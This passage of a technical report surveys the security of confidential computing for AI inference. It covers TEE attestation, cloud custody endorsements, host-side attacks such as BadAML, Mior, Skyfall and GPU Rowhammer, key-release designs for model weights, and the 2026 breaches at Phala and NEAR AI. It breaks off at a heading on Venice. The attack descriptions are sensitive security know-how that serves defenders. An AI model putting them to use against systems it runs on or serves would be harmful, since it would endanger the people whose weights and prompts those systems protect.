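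The client must not send a prompt until attestation has succeeded. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* session in November 2025, Paul Wouters said that formal analyses did not cover how to stop a program from using the connection too early. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a client-side gate called TLSLatch. It lets the client's first message out and holds everything after the server's reply until the client has checked evidence about the server's Diffie-Hellman share. In the toy example, the evidence would cover the node's share, 21, but the client would have received 19, so the gate would drop the waiting data.

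The IETF has not chosen between the approaches. The charter of its SEAT group, set up to design attested TLS, forbids changing existing TLS messages or how TLS derives keys. That seems to rule out the level 2 fix. The charter also calls for formal analysis alongside the design work.

At the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, Ionuț Mihalcea asked why the analysis considered only leaks of the TLS key, when another key might leak instead. Sardar replied that this was the case in which they had found the attack. The chairs said the group had to adopt a document on use cases before comparing solutions. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page showed that this was the only document the group had adopted by late September. One vulnerable draft had been withdrawn in July, but its successor was still under development.

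Sardar has a stake in the choice between the drafts, as a co-author of the main alternative. That draft, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), exchanges evidence after the handshake. Four of the rival draft's five authors also signed it, however, so the two sides overlap. The alternative also has a gap. Jonathan Hoyland told the March meeting that two attestations sent over one connection aren't linked to each other, so the client can't be sure that both came from the same device.

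### What the clouds sign about custody

Even a perfect binding shows only that the connection ends in a particular TEE. If an attacker has physical possession of that TEE, they can attack the memory bus. An operator can address this risk with a custody endorsement, a signed statement that it has physical custody of a particular chip.

The three largest clouds provide different evidence, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes for the first half of 2026:

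| Service | Who signs for custody | What carries the signature | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS | The attestation itself | No hardware memory encryption |
| Azure confidential virtual machines | Microsoft | A certificate for the virtual TPM's signing key | The processor's quote measures Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's system |
| Google Cloud confidential virtual machines | Nobody | Nothing | The same quote could come from a machine elsewhere |
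| Google Confidential Space | Google | A token from Google's verification service | Runs only containers, not whole virtual machines |

Google's signed firmware measurements don't prove that a machine is in Google's data centre, because anyone with a TDX server can run the published firmware at home and get a quote that looks like one from there.

Azure does say where the machine is, but its evidence takes more work to check. A verifier must follow certificates from both Intel and Microsoft, replay the start-up log and confirm that the virtual TPM's evidence belongs with the processor's quote. Microsoft has published the source code of its software layer, but a customer can't rebuild it and show that the result matches the running copy.

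Smaller hosting companies such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out TDX servers without such a layer, and they don't sign anything about custody either. Manifold Labs uses a network address as a partial substitute. According to Patidar and colleagues, the company's key server records the address from which a virtual machine first attests and refuses later requests from any other address. This makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk and start it elsewhere, but it doesn't show who can open the server.

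### Three ways to add custody evidence

**Data Center Execution Assurance** is the goal of showing that a TEE runs in a cloud provider's protected data center rather than someone's lab. An academic paper later turned the idea into a design that links the processor's identity to TPM evidence. The design is meant to work even if the hypervisor is malicious, and it doesn't require the operator to sign an endorsement.

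**Proof of Cloud** is an alliance that keeps a registry of machines. At its first level, people inspect specific TEE hardware and confirm that a named provider controls it, so they share responsibility for that claim with the operator. The second level would use the TPM design, and the third would monitor machines continuously.

In Intel's **Platform Ownership Endorsement** scheme, the operator signs the machine's Platform Instance ID, which every quote from Intel's standard system already includes. An earlier proposal used the processor's Platform Provisioning ID instead. An endorsement of the Platform Instance ID is easier to withdraw because an SGX factory reset replaces that ID.

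If a thief steals a server's attestation key, the operator can reset the machine to give it a new identifier and endorse only that one. The thief can still forge quotes with the old identifier, and the operator's signature on the old endorsement still verifies. The reset therefore protects clients only if they check that an endorsement is current.

Little of this was ready when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared:

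| Scheme | Who vouches | Status in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The processor and a TPM | Published design; not deployed in Proof of Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud | Human witnesses | First level operating; no searchable public registry |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The operator | Specification published; tools not shipped |

Intel has described a later version that would place the endorsement inside the quote. Operators have a reason to wait for it, since they might have to discard any system they built for separate endorsements. Google was reportedly working on its own link between quotes and its cloud machines, using the older identifier. Nobody had announced an equivalent of Intel's scheme for AMD's SEV-SNP.

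Proof of Cloud does not need a chip maker's cooperation, but somebody has to inspect every processor. This may be practical for a small network, though it would be slow for a cloud company with many thousands of servers.

### What an endorsement is worth

A TEE is supposed to keep the operator out, but users who rely on a custody endorsement must trust the operator again. One reader objected below the essay, "TEE doesn’t work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" (GCE is Google's cloud service.) The essay's author replied that the cloud providers' physical custody of the machines closes the specific gap that the memory attacks exposed.

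The reply is reasonable, because relying on the endorsement requires less trust than using an ordinary cloud. One administrator can copy a prompt from an unprotected server with a few commands, but reading it from the memory bus of an endorsed confidential server takes an interposer and a way past the guards. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who argues that it makes no business sense to order staff to steal from customers when one whistleblower could destroy the business.

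An endorsement also limits the use of stolen keys. Intel certifies each server's signing key together with the server's identifier, so a thief who extracts a key from a server outside the cloud can't put a cloud server's identifier on a forged quote. A client that accepts only endorsed machines would reject the forged quote. Secret Network already makes a similar distinction by automatically admitting machines hosted on Azure, based on Microsoft's signature, and requiring approval for others.

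But the operator's signature proves only that the operator made the statement. A careless operator could endorse a server that it later sells, or one that a customer keeps in a private room. A thief who steals a key from an endorsed machine can also use it until the operator discovers the theft.

Sakurai makes a broader claim for TEE Anchor, a proposal for showing that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. Sakurai argues that if the organisation makes physical attacks infeasible, this evidence protects against both diversion and relay attacks. Under that assumption, the argument is sound for diversion but weaker for relays, because a software bug can leak a TLS key from a well-guarded server. An attacker with the key could relay evidence from a properly endorsed machine while the client encrypted its data to the attacker. A client therefore needs both proof of custody and a strong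 binding between the evidence and the connection.

### Compelled access

An endorsement that the server is in the operator's building doesn't protect against a government that can give the operator orders, because the endorsement remains true while the operator carries them out.

A secret legal demand is much harder to notice than an interposer, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, since it can go through the company's lawyers and nobody has to break into a building. The operator controls the network and the firmware supply and could collect whatever passes through them. If the user's connection really ends inside the TEE, the network traffic is only ciphertext, and the operator would need to weaken the firmware, attack the machine physically or obtain keys from the chip maker to read it.

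The essay advises users to assume that a TEE's guarantees fail if a government has jurisdiction over the infrastructure and all its communication paths. This worst-case planning rule matters more for a dissident or a foreign ministry than for a company that mainly fears criminals and dishonest staff.

An endorsement can help such users choose, because they can learn from it which company holds the machine and therefore whose laws may apply. Intel's scheme would let hosting companies in many countries sign for their own servers. But copying the same secret to several countries would make it less safe, since any one of their governments could then demand it. Sardar and colleagues quote a statement by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that confidential computing alone can't meet the requirements for digital sovereignty and doesn't remove a customer's dependence on other services,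 such as those that manage identities and keys.

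## What can a malicious host do without touching the hardware?

Guards and custody endorsements protect against people who open the server, but an attacker who controls the host's software can work remotely. The operator's statement about where the machine is remains true during such an attack.

A confidential virtual machine depends on the host even if the host is malicious. It starts without knowing how much memory it has or which devices it can use, so the host has to tell it. The host also passes on device data, signals when a timer has expired, assigns physical memory and decides when the machine runs. Memory encryption hides the contents of the machine's memory from the host, but it doesn't stop the host from abusing these services. Designers made an assumption about each service, and researchers have since found attacks that break these assumptions.

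### Firmware tables that contain programs

When a computer starts, its firmware gives the operating system ACPI tables, which describe the hardware. Some contain small programs, written in a language called AML, that the operating system runs with full kernel privileges, for example to switch on a device. This was reasonable when the firmware and the operating system belonged to the same owner. In a cloud, however, the host writes the tables and passes them to the virtual machine.

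*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated on Linux and Windows that a hostile host can put its own AML code into a virtual machine's ACPI tables. The virtual machine then runs that code itself, so memory encryption doesn't block it. According to the University of Tokyo (2025), the attack works on any processor or operating system, and attestation doesn't detect it. On an inference node, the code could copy each prompt after decryption while all the measurements still matched.

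Measuring the ACPI tables would help, but they vary with the amount of memory, the number of processors and the devices, so a verifier would need a reference value for every configuration it accepts. *BadAML* instead proposes a sandbox that lets AML reach only unencrypted memory. The legitimate AML in the paper's tests never needed to reach encrypted memory. The paper's slides report an overhead of 14.7% per AML memory access on Linux and 75.8% on Windows, but such accesses are few and happen mostly at start-up.

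The researchers first presented the attack in 2024, and products were still adding defenses against it in 2026. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* reproduces an advisory for Contrast, the Edgeless Systems product that also had a relay flaw. Contrast's threat model assumes a hostile host, so the product was supposed to withstand this attack. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), a proposed Linux patch, applies the same idea as the sandbox by blocking AML's access to any page marked as private.

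### Interrupts at a chosen moment

An interrupt makes the processor pause a program and run a short routine called a handler. *Heckler* (2024) explains that a confidential virtual machine must accept interrupts from the host because it needs them for timers and device notifications.

Linux also had an older mechanism that let programs request a service from the operating system by raising a particular interrupt. The handler left its answer in a processor register. The kernel assumed that only a program inside the machine would raise this interrupt, but a hypervisor could inject it from outside. If the host did so just as a program finished checking a password, the handler's answer could overwrite the result and turn a refusal into an acceptance, without breaking the encryption or changing the measured code.

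Linux developers responded by disabling this old kind of request by default in confidential virtual machines. More generally, a virtual machine should accept only the interrupts it expects. AMD processors have an optional mode that restricts what the hypervisor can inject.

### Memory that changes behind the program's back

CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD processors, let a malicious host undo a virtual machine's latest writes. A processor keeps recent writes in its cache and copies them to memory later, but the host could run an instruction that empties the cache without copying anything. A program that had just raised its count of failed logins from 0 to 1 might then read 0 again. AMD fixed the flaw on its third-generation EPYC processors with new microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor.

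*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) describes a flaw in how AMD processors track the stack pointer. This pointer marks where a program keeps its current data and the place in the code it should return to. By shifting it, the host can make the virtual machine run code the host chooses. The flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to The Hacker News (2026). AMD rated its severity at only 4.6 out of 10.

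The newest flaw of this kind, Mior, concerns the table an AMD processor uses to record who owns each page of memory. AMD's security processor fills in this table at start-up, and the hardware then uses it to keep the hypervisor out. The security processor's writes travel across the Infinity Fabric, a network that connects the parts of the chip package. According to XCA, the website of the ETH Zurich researchers behind Mior, AMD designed this network when a server's BIOS and hypervisor could be trusted. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, but both can still change the network's routes.

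The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers then redirected the security processor's writes to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was never filled in, so the hypervisor could rewrite its protections.

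The researchers then switched on debugging for a virtual machine whose settings prohibited it, which let them read and change its memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's signed reports described the harmless software. They ran the tests on one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135, and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors potentially affected.

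The false report is the greater danger to a model owner. A key server would receive the measurement of the approved inference program but give the key for the weights to a different program. A custody endorsement wouldn't prevent this, since the machine is genuine and in the right building. But Mior, as described, only makes a compromised machine misreport its own software, whereas an attestation key stolen with TEE.fail can sign quotes from anywhere.

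The same group has found several related flaws. Its earlier attack Fabricked and *RMPocalypse* (2025) both corrupted the same ownership table in different ways, and *RMPocalypse* affected every processor that supports SEV-SNP. Staleus, which XCA confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5, undermines the security processor's view of memory. The researchers argue that the network's configuration has too many interacting parts to test exhaustively or verify formally. If so, fixing reported flaws one at a time is unlikely to prevent more attacks of this kind.

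### Watching a program at work

A host that can neither read nor alter a virtual machine can still observe how it behaves. TDXRay recovered prompts by monitoring the cache during tokenization. A tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a large table, so the memory it accesses depends on the prompt.

AMD usually advises developers to avoid making memory accesses depend on secret data. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* concerns features that let a host monitor and divide up the shared cache and memory bandwidth. Researchers used these features to spy on SEV-SNP virtual machines. AMD considers these techniques outside its threat model and recommends constant-time algorithms, which cryptographers already use. Ordinary tokenizers don't follow this advice, but their developers could make them scan the whole table for every lookup, so that they access the same memory regardless of the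 prompt. This would be slower, though tokenization is a small part of inference.

Some channels have a simpler remedy. In another attack, researchers recovered bytes of encryption keys by reading the processor's energy meter. AMD replied that a setting in SEV-SNP restricts or disables the hypervisor's access to the meter. A user can rely on this setting only if the verifier checks that it is on.

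The host also carries the encrypted answer, and the usual ciphers hide the text but not its length. If a service sends each token as soon as it is ready, the answer "You have diabetes" might leave as three messages of 3, 5 and 9 characters, counting the spaces. The host can then rule out every sentence that doesn't fit this pattern, though other sentences also fit it. The service can prevent this by padding all messages to the same length or by sending many tokens together.

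Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, extracts the data itself. To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where in its cache to look, then checks the full address. According to *SKYFALL*, an attacker's address and a protected address can share a hash, so a wrong guess can briefly select protected data, which the attacker can then infer from timing. The Hacker News reports that the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine this way. They changed the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, but say a real attacker could instead step the machine forward to that point. The key that decrypts a model's weights is a similar target.

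### What published firmware would settle

The cloud company usually supplies the virtual firmware that starts a confidential VM, even though the VM is supposed to keep that company out. *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2024) calls trust in such firmware a fundamental problem that needs a long-term solution.

Neither Google nor Microsoft gives customers everything they need to check the provider's software. Google's customers can confirm which file is running but can't read its source code, while Azure's customers can read the paravisor's source code but can't confirm that Azure runs that code.

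A reproducible build would link the firmware's published source code to the measurement in a quote, because the same source would always compile to exactly the same file. Anyone could then build the firmware, hash it and compare the result with the measurement. If they matched, any back door in the firmware would have to come from the published code or the tools that compiled it, and a single reader who found it could warn every customer.

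Someone still has to read the published code, and do so again for each new version. Even many readers can miss accidental bugs, as happens with other open-source software. Publishing the firmware also would not have stopped BadAML, because the hostile program arrives in tables that the host supplies, and even flawless firmware would pass them on. It would not have stopped Mior either, which works below the virtual firmware. Reproducible builds would therefore solve the problem of unknown cloud code, but the virtual machine would still have to check what the host sends it.

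### Memory errors that cross from GPU to processor

A device can also send harmful data to the processor, and in 2026 researchers showed how to make a GPU do this using Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. These chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Activating one row many thousands of times can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips, so an attacker can change data in a row without accessing it.

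A GPU stores its page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, in its own memory. Flipping a bit in one entry can give an ordinary GPU program control of its own page table, and therefore access to all of the GPU's memory. Page-table entries can also point to the CPU's memory, so the program can then read and alter that too.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, tested 25 GPUs and found nearly all of the RTX A6000 cards vulnerable to Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory. Tom's Hardware reports that a second group's attack, GeForge, caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000. Both attacks reached the CPU's memory only when the IOMMU, which restricts devices' access to memory, was switched off. According to Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

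*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also got past the IOMMU. NVIDIA's driver runs on the processor and shares some data structures with the GPU. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to these structures, and the driver used some of the values without checking them. A compromised GPU could therefore corrupt the driver and take over the whole machine. The paper recommends that the driver copy everything the GPU sends and check it before use.

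| Attack | GPUs on which it caused flips | Error correction | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000, among 25 Ampere and Ada cards tested | Off | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On for the A6000 attack | On or off |

None of these GPUs was in confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with Hopper. They are workstation and consumer cards, mostly from the Ampere generation. GPUBreach lists the effect of confidential mode on its attack as "Unknown".

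Confidential mode should make the attack harder, because one virtual machine has the GPU to itself and a hostile host can't simply start its own program on it. Staging buffers also keep the GPU out of the virtual machine's private memory, though giving the GPU direct access would remove that barrier. The driver is a more worrying route because it runs inside the confidential virtual machine. Link encryption proves that data came from the GPU, but not that the GPU is still behaving properly.

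Data-centre GPUs are probably more resistant because they use stacked HBM instead of the GDDR6 on the vulnerable cards, and their memory has error correction. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) found no bit flips on the one HBM card it tested, an A30. But that card has HBM2, whereas an H100 has HBM3, and NVIDIA says in its notice that Hopper and Blackwell may be affected. NVIDIA's list of confidential platforms also includes the RTX Pro 6000, which uses GDDR7. Researchers have not yet managed to induce bit flips on the GDDR7 cards they have tested.

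GPUThor also showed the limits of error correction. The GPUs it attacked can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. A toy code with the same ability stores each bit four times:

| Stored copies of 0 | Flips | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 1 | Corrects the value to 0 |
| 0011 | 2 | Detects an error it can't correct |
| 0111 | 3 | "Corrects" the value to 1 and raises no alarm |

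Earlier attacks caused too few bit flips to put three in one block. GPUThor caused up to 23,500 times as many per gigabyte as the first GPU attack. On an A6000 with error correction on, it found one usable silent error and used it to take over the machine, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors were also exploitable with the IOMMU off, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after finding one. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack gained control of memory in less than two minutes.

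### Which flaws an update can repair

| Flaw | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| BadAML, Heckler | New software inside the virtual machine | Nothing, once the new version is running |
| CacheWarp, Mior, Skyfall | Microcode or firmware from AMD | Related flaws in the same design |
| Cache side channels | Programs whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets | The shared cache |
| GPU Rowhammer | Error correction, IOMMU, monitoring | The vulnerable memory cells |
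| Deterministic memory encryption | New processors | Every chip already sold |

A customer who controls the virtual machine can make the first kind of repair alone. Fixes for the processor take longer and depend on more companies. AMD's firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall both date from 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to deliver the platform firmware to server makers only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Operators then have to install it. A hostile operator has no reason to do so, so verifiers need to reject machines with old version numbers.

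Rowhammer exploits the way memory cells hold their charge, which no update can change. OSG (2026), which advises a network of research computing centres, says that a new GPU driver can't fully solve the problem. It passes on NVIDIA's advice to combine error correction with the IOMMU, watch for unusual memory errors and use data-centre GPUs where security matters most. Operators can also move confidential work to a GPU with different memory, but they can't avoid the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits by switching to another current Intel or AMD server processor.

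## Which design principles are proposed for layered trust, and what happened where they were missing?

Customers can't redesign a processor's memory encryption, and a firmware fix can take months to reach a server. But whoever builds an inference service decides which program runs inside the TEE, which programs get the keys, and who can change either choice. Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic set out a reference design for these decisions in their 2025 white paper.

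The design follows RAND's advice on protecting the weights of dangerous models. Irregular says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the agreement between the two documents isn't independent support. A better test came in November 2026, when serious weaknesses came to light at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three companies that sell private inference. In each case the cause was how people had built or run the service, not the chips.

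### A small program that holds no secrets

In the reference design, the TEE contains a program that loads and runs a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want this program to work with any model and contain no secrets. The builders leave it unencrypted because the model owner, the service provider and preferably the users need to inspect it. Anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it, so a decryption key hidden inside would soon be public. Secrets therefore have to be supplied after the program has started and its identity has been verified.

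A generic loader also needs fewer changes, because a company can replace the encrypted weights without changing the measured program. If the company built a new program for every model, the measurement would change with each release and auditors would have to start again.

The program should be small because a bug anywhere in it can expose everything it handles. An error in the code that reads prompts, contacts the key server, or looks up network addresses could let an attacker run commands inside the TEE. The last two are at risk because a hostile host can pose as the machine at the other end. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise builders to start from an empty container image, add only the libraries the loader needs, and audit those. The program should communicate externally only through one defined channel, with a short list of permitted destinations.

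Even a minimal set of trusted software is large, because an inference program usually needs an operating system kernel, a GPU driver and a large library such as PyTorch. A serious flaw in any of them endangers the weights and the prompts. Builders can still remove functions that inference doesn't use.

### How the node gets the key to the weights

The model owner normally encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key that never leaves the key service. The owner can store the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights, because a thief who takes both still can't decrypt either.

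For a toy version, suppose that wrapping adds the second key to the data key and keeps the last two digits. The data key is 47 and the second key is 85, so the wrapped key is 32. Key release then works as follows:

1. The program in the TEE fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped key, 32, through the host.
2. It obtains a one-time pair of keys and an attestation document that includes the public one.
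3. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the attestation document and the 32.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements and settings with its policy. If anything is wrong, it refuses.
5. If everything matches, the key service subtracts 85 from 32 and recovers 47. It encrypts the 47 with the one-time public key and sends back the result.
6. The program opens the reply with its private key and uses the 47 to decrypt the weights.

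The host relays everything but cannot read the 47 or the 85. It also cannot reuse the reply later, because a TEE started later will have a different one-time key.

With wrapping, the key service handles one short key instead of hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The owner can also change the second key by wrapping the data key again, without re-encrypting the weights. But a thief who copied the old files could still open them if the old second key leaked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat the theft of encrypted weights as a real loss, since the thief can wait for a leak or for advances in code-breaking. They also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model, partly because a single key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data, and weights are very large.

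The policy check in step 4 needs more than the launch measurements. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem for a company that licenses an expensive model to a customer, who will run it on the customer's own infrastructure. Large services usually package their programs as containers and start them with Kubernetes. The attestation covers what a node loads at launch, but the containers start later, so two containers on one node have the same attestation even if they run different programs. A key service that checked only the launch measurements would give the key to any container on the node.

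Confidential AI needed a separate identity for each program. It couldn't take that identity from the part of Kubernetes that assigns work to nodes, because the customer may control that part and could lie. The key that decrypts the weights goes only to an approved container image started with approved arguments. The same image started with different arguments gets only the encrypted weights. The arguments matter because a single option could switch on logging or leave a control interface without a password.

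### Where to put the key service

The policy is only as strong as the protection against changing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

| Place | What it offers | Who has to be trusted | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model owner's account with the cloud company that runs the node | Ready-made support for attested key release | The cloud company, and everyone who can administer the account | One edited rule can release the key |
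| A machine the model owner controls | The cloud company can't edit the policy | The model owner's staff and engineering | The owner has to build a secure key server and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | The TEE and the code inside it | Keeping the key when the machine restarts |

The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but it lets the company, which also runs the hardware, bypass the hardware's protections. Anyone who steals an administrator password can do the same. Moving the service to the owner's machine prevents both, but it makes the owner's engineers responsible for the attestation check, which they may get wrong. Intel made a serious mistake of this kind in its quote-checking library, which it fixed in August 2026.

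RAND's two highest security levels in effect require the third arrangement. Some TEEs have no permanent storage for secrets, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that is always on. A crash would erase the key, but most owners could recover because they still have the unencrypted weights. For the most dangerous models, the two companies also suggest destroying those weights as soon as the encrypted copy is ready. An owner who did both would need several TEEs holding the same key, or one power failure could destroy the model.

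The right place for control of a key also depends on whose secret the key protects. A model owner who controls the key to its own weights gains no new power over anyone. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which users encrypt their prompts through a key service that releases the key only to an attested TEE. A model owner who can edit that service's release policy can read the prompts. A system meant to protect both weights and prompts may therefore need two key services, or one whose policy neither the model owner nor the users can change alone.

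The service's owner should log every key release, wherever the service is. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a node needs to load the weights.

A June 2026 incident at Phala, which rents out confidential virtual machines, shows how a key can reach the wrong code without a fault in the TEE. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), part of the interface that customers use to manage their machines didn't check who owned a machine. An attacker used this gap to change a start-up script on about 100 machines belonging to other people. Each machine restarted, unlocked its secrets and ran the attacker's script, which copied the secrets out.

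The processors and the attestation system worked as designed, and nobody broke into the key service, but the secrets went to machines whose start-up script an attacker had just replaced. All the affected machines used the off-chain service. Machines using the on-chain service were safe because, according to Phala, changes to them take a different path that the bug couldn't reach. That supports keeping code approval separate from the operator's everyday control system, although it doesn't show that doing so requires a blockchain. The attack lasted about a day, and a customer noticed it before Phala did.

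### From source code to measurement

A key policy that names an approved measurement protects people only if someone knows what the measured program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say each party must be able to read the source code and confirm that the running program comes from it.

For the first part, the model owner and the service provider can share the code only with each other or publish it. Users can check how the program handles their prompts only if the code is public.

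For the second, it matters who compiles the code. If the model owner does, users can't rule out added code that records their prompts. If the service provider does, the model owner can't rule out added code that copies the weights. An outsider might also tamper with the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that tools for building enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

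A reproducible build removes the need to trust whoever compiles the program, because the other parties can repeat the build and compare the results. This works only if every stage is reproducible. The stages are usually compiling the program, making the container image, and packaging or signing that image for the TEE. If the packaging tool records the time, two builds of the same code at different times will have different hashes.

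If a build isn't reproducible, an expert can use analysis software to compare the finished program with its source. The parties can also adopt a ready-made program that an outside group has checked, but then they have to judge whether those checks were genuine.

Even with reproducible builds, an operator can briefly run a different version for a single user. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs that address this by keeping attestations and code changes over time, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. If users' software also rejects any measurement that isn't in the log, an operator has to publish a malicious version before using it.

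A log needs protection against its own keeper, and one way to provide it is to use the formula that measured boot uses for its registers. In the toy version of that formula, the entries 412, 305 and 958 gave 281. If the keeper later deletes the 305, the result is 842, and anyone who wrote down 281 will notice. Auditors also have to compare values with each other, or the keeper could show each of them a different log.

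### Removing old versions

The "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack is possible when a key service still accepts a retired program with a known bug. Suppose version 5 of a loader fixes a bug in version 4, but nobody removes version 4 from the list of approved measurements. If a hostile host then starts version 4, every attestation check passes, because the machine is genuine and is running that version. The only defence is to change the policy so that it rejects version 4. Users' software needs the same update, or it will keep sending prompts to the old version.

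Removal stops only new releases. A node already running version 4 has the weights in memory, and a hostile operator has no reason to switch it off.

If three parties must agree on every policy change so that no single party controls the policy, removing a dangerous version could take days. One solution is to require all three to approve a new version but let any one of them remove an old one. A dishonest party could then shut down the service, but confidential computing doesn't promise to prevent that anyway.

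Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can obtain the key to the model weights, someone can probably also decrypt the weights outside any TEE.

### Phala: a server in bypass mode

The first of the November cases came from an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November, each containing a unique web link and false login details. If anyone used them, Dragos knew that somebody had read that prompt. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports breaches at three inference providers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), none of the three knew until the researchers told them, and the earliest breach had begun in mid-July.

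Some of the stolen prompts carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is the provider's promise not to store them. That promise doesn't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive. Private inference is meant to replace such promises with a technical barrier.

OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many providers, announced on 22 November that it had removed three of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that Dragos didn't name the breached providers and that OpenRouter hadn't named the removed ones by 1 December. Miller writes that OpenRouter apparently removed AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala had been handling 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for OpenRouter, but this traffic stopped after 11 November.

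Of these three, Phala sells only TEE-based inference. Miller, who links to Phala's incident report, says the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if it had been used properly.

The server in this case wasn't using the hardware's protection, so the hardware itself didn't fail. The missing principle is that secrets should go only to attested code. Key release enforces this for weights, since a key service can refuse keys to a machine in the wrong mode. Whoever sends a prompt needs to make an equivalent check. The problem wasn't entirely new, as the developer Steve Phillips had already reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a bypass mode.

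Attestation could probably have revealed it. A sender that required fresh evidence from the machine receiving the prompt, and rejected any bypass setting, should have refused to send the prompt. But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter. Those users connected to OpenRouter rather than to a TEE, so they depended on someone further along the route to check the attestation.

Miller says TEE providers are overrepresented among the three, because together they handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. That comparison proves little, because a provider's chance of a breach doesn't depend much on how many tokens it handles, and one case out of three is a very small sample.

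### NEAR AI: an open administrative route

NEAR AI runs open models in TEEs. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, says that an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that serves the company's models, to run code on one inference server. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't use TEEs. On 8 November the attacker could have read requests in progress on the inference server, including confidential ones, but NEAR AI doesn't say whether this happened.

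The hardware again kept the host out as designed, but the attacker was already inside the protected program, where prompts are readable. NEAR AI says that confidential computing doesn't protect against a flaw in the software inside the environment.

NEAR AI attributes the problem to a vulnerability in SGLang, which it reported to the project, while Miller points to NEAR AI's own choices. SGLang has an administrative route for updating a model's weights that can run data it receives as code. The route is supposed to be protected by a password, but NEAR AI didn't set one in its configuration. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, then let an outside request reach an administrative route.

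Both accounts can be true. A function that runs incoming data as code is dangerous even with a password, and NEAR AI was responsible for the missing password and the faulty proxy. The relevant design principle is to keep the program small. A node that loads its weights once, after key release, doesn't need a way to replace them while it is running, and omitting that function would have prevented this attack.

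An automated check of the attestation would have passed throughout, because the server was running exactly the software and configuration that NEAR AI had published. A person could see the weakness by reading that configuration. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July. It noted in August that the administrative routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. On its incident page, teemoon acknowledges that its audits missed both steps of the chain: the bug in the proxy and the route that could run code.

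The reviewers had dozens of images to review in a few months, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a stable loader. Each image gave the reviewers more to read and left them less time to follow up earlier warnings.

NEAR AI has fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials. Its report doesn't mention making users' software reject the old version's measurement. If users' software still accepts that measurement, a hostile host could start the vulnerable version and exploit the flaw against anyone who connects.

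### Venice: a key outside the encryption

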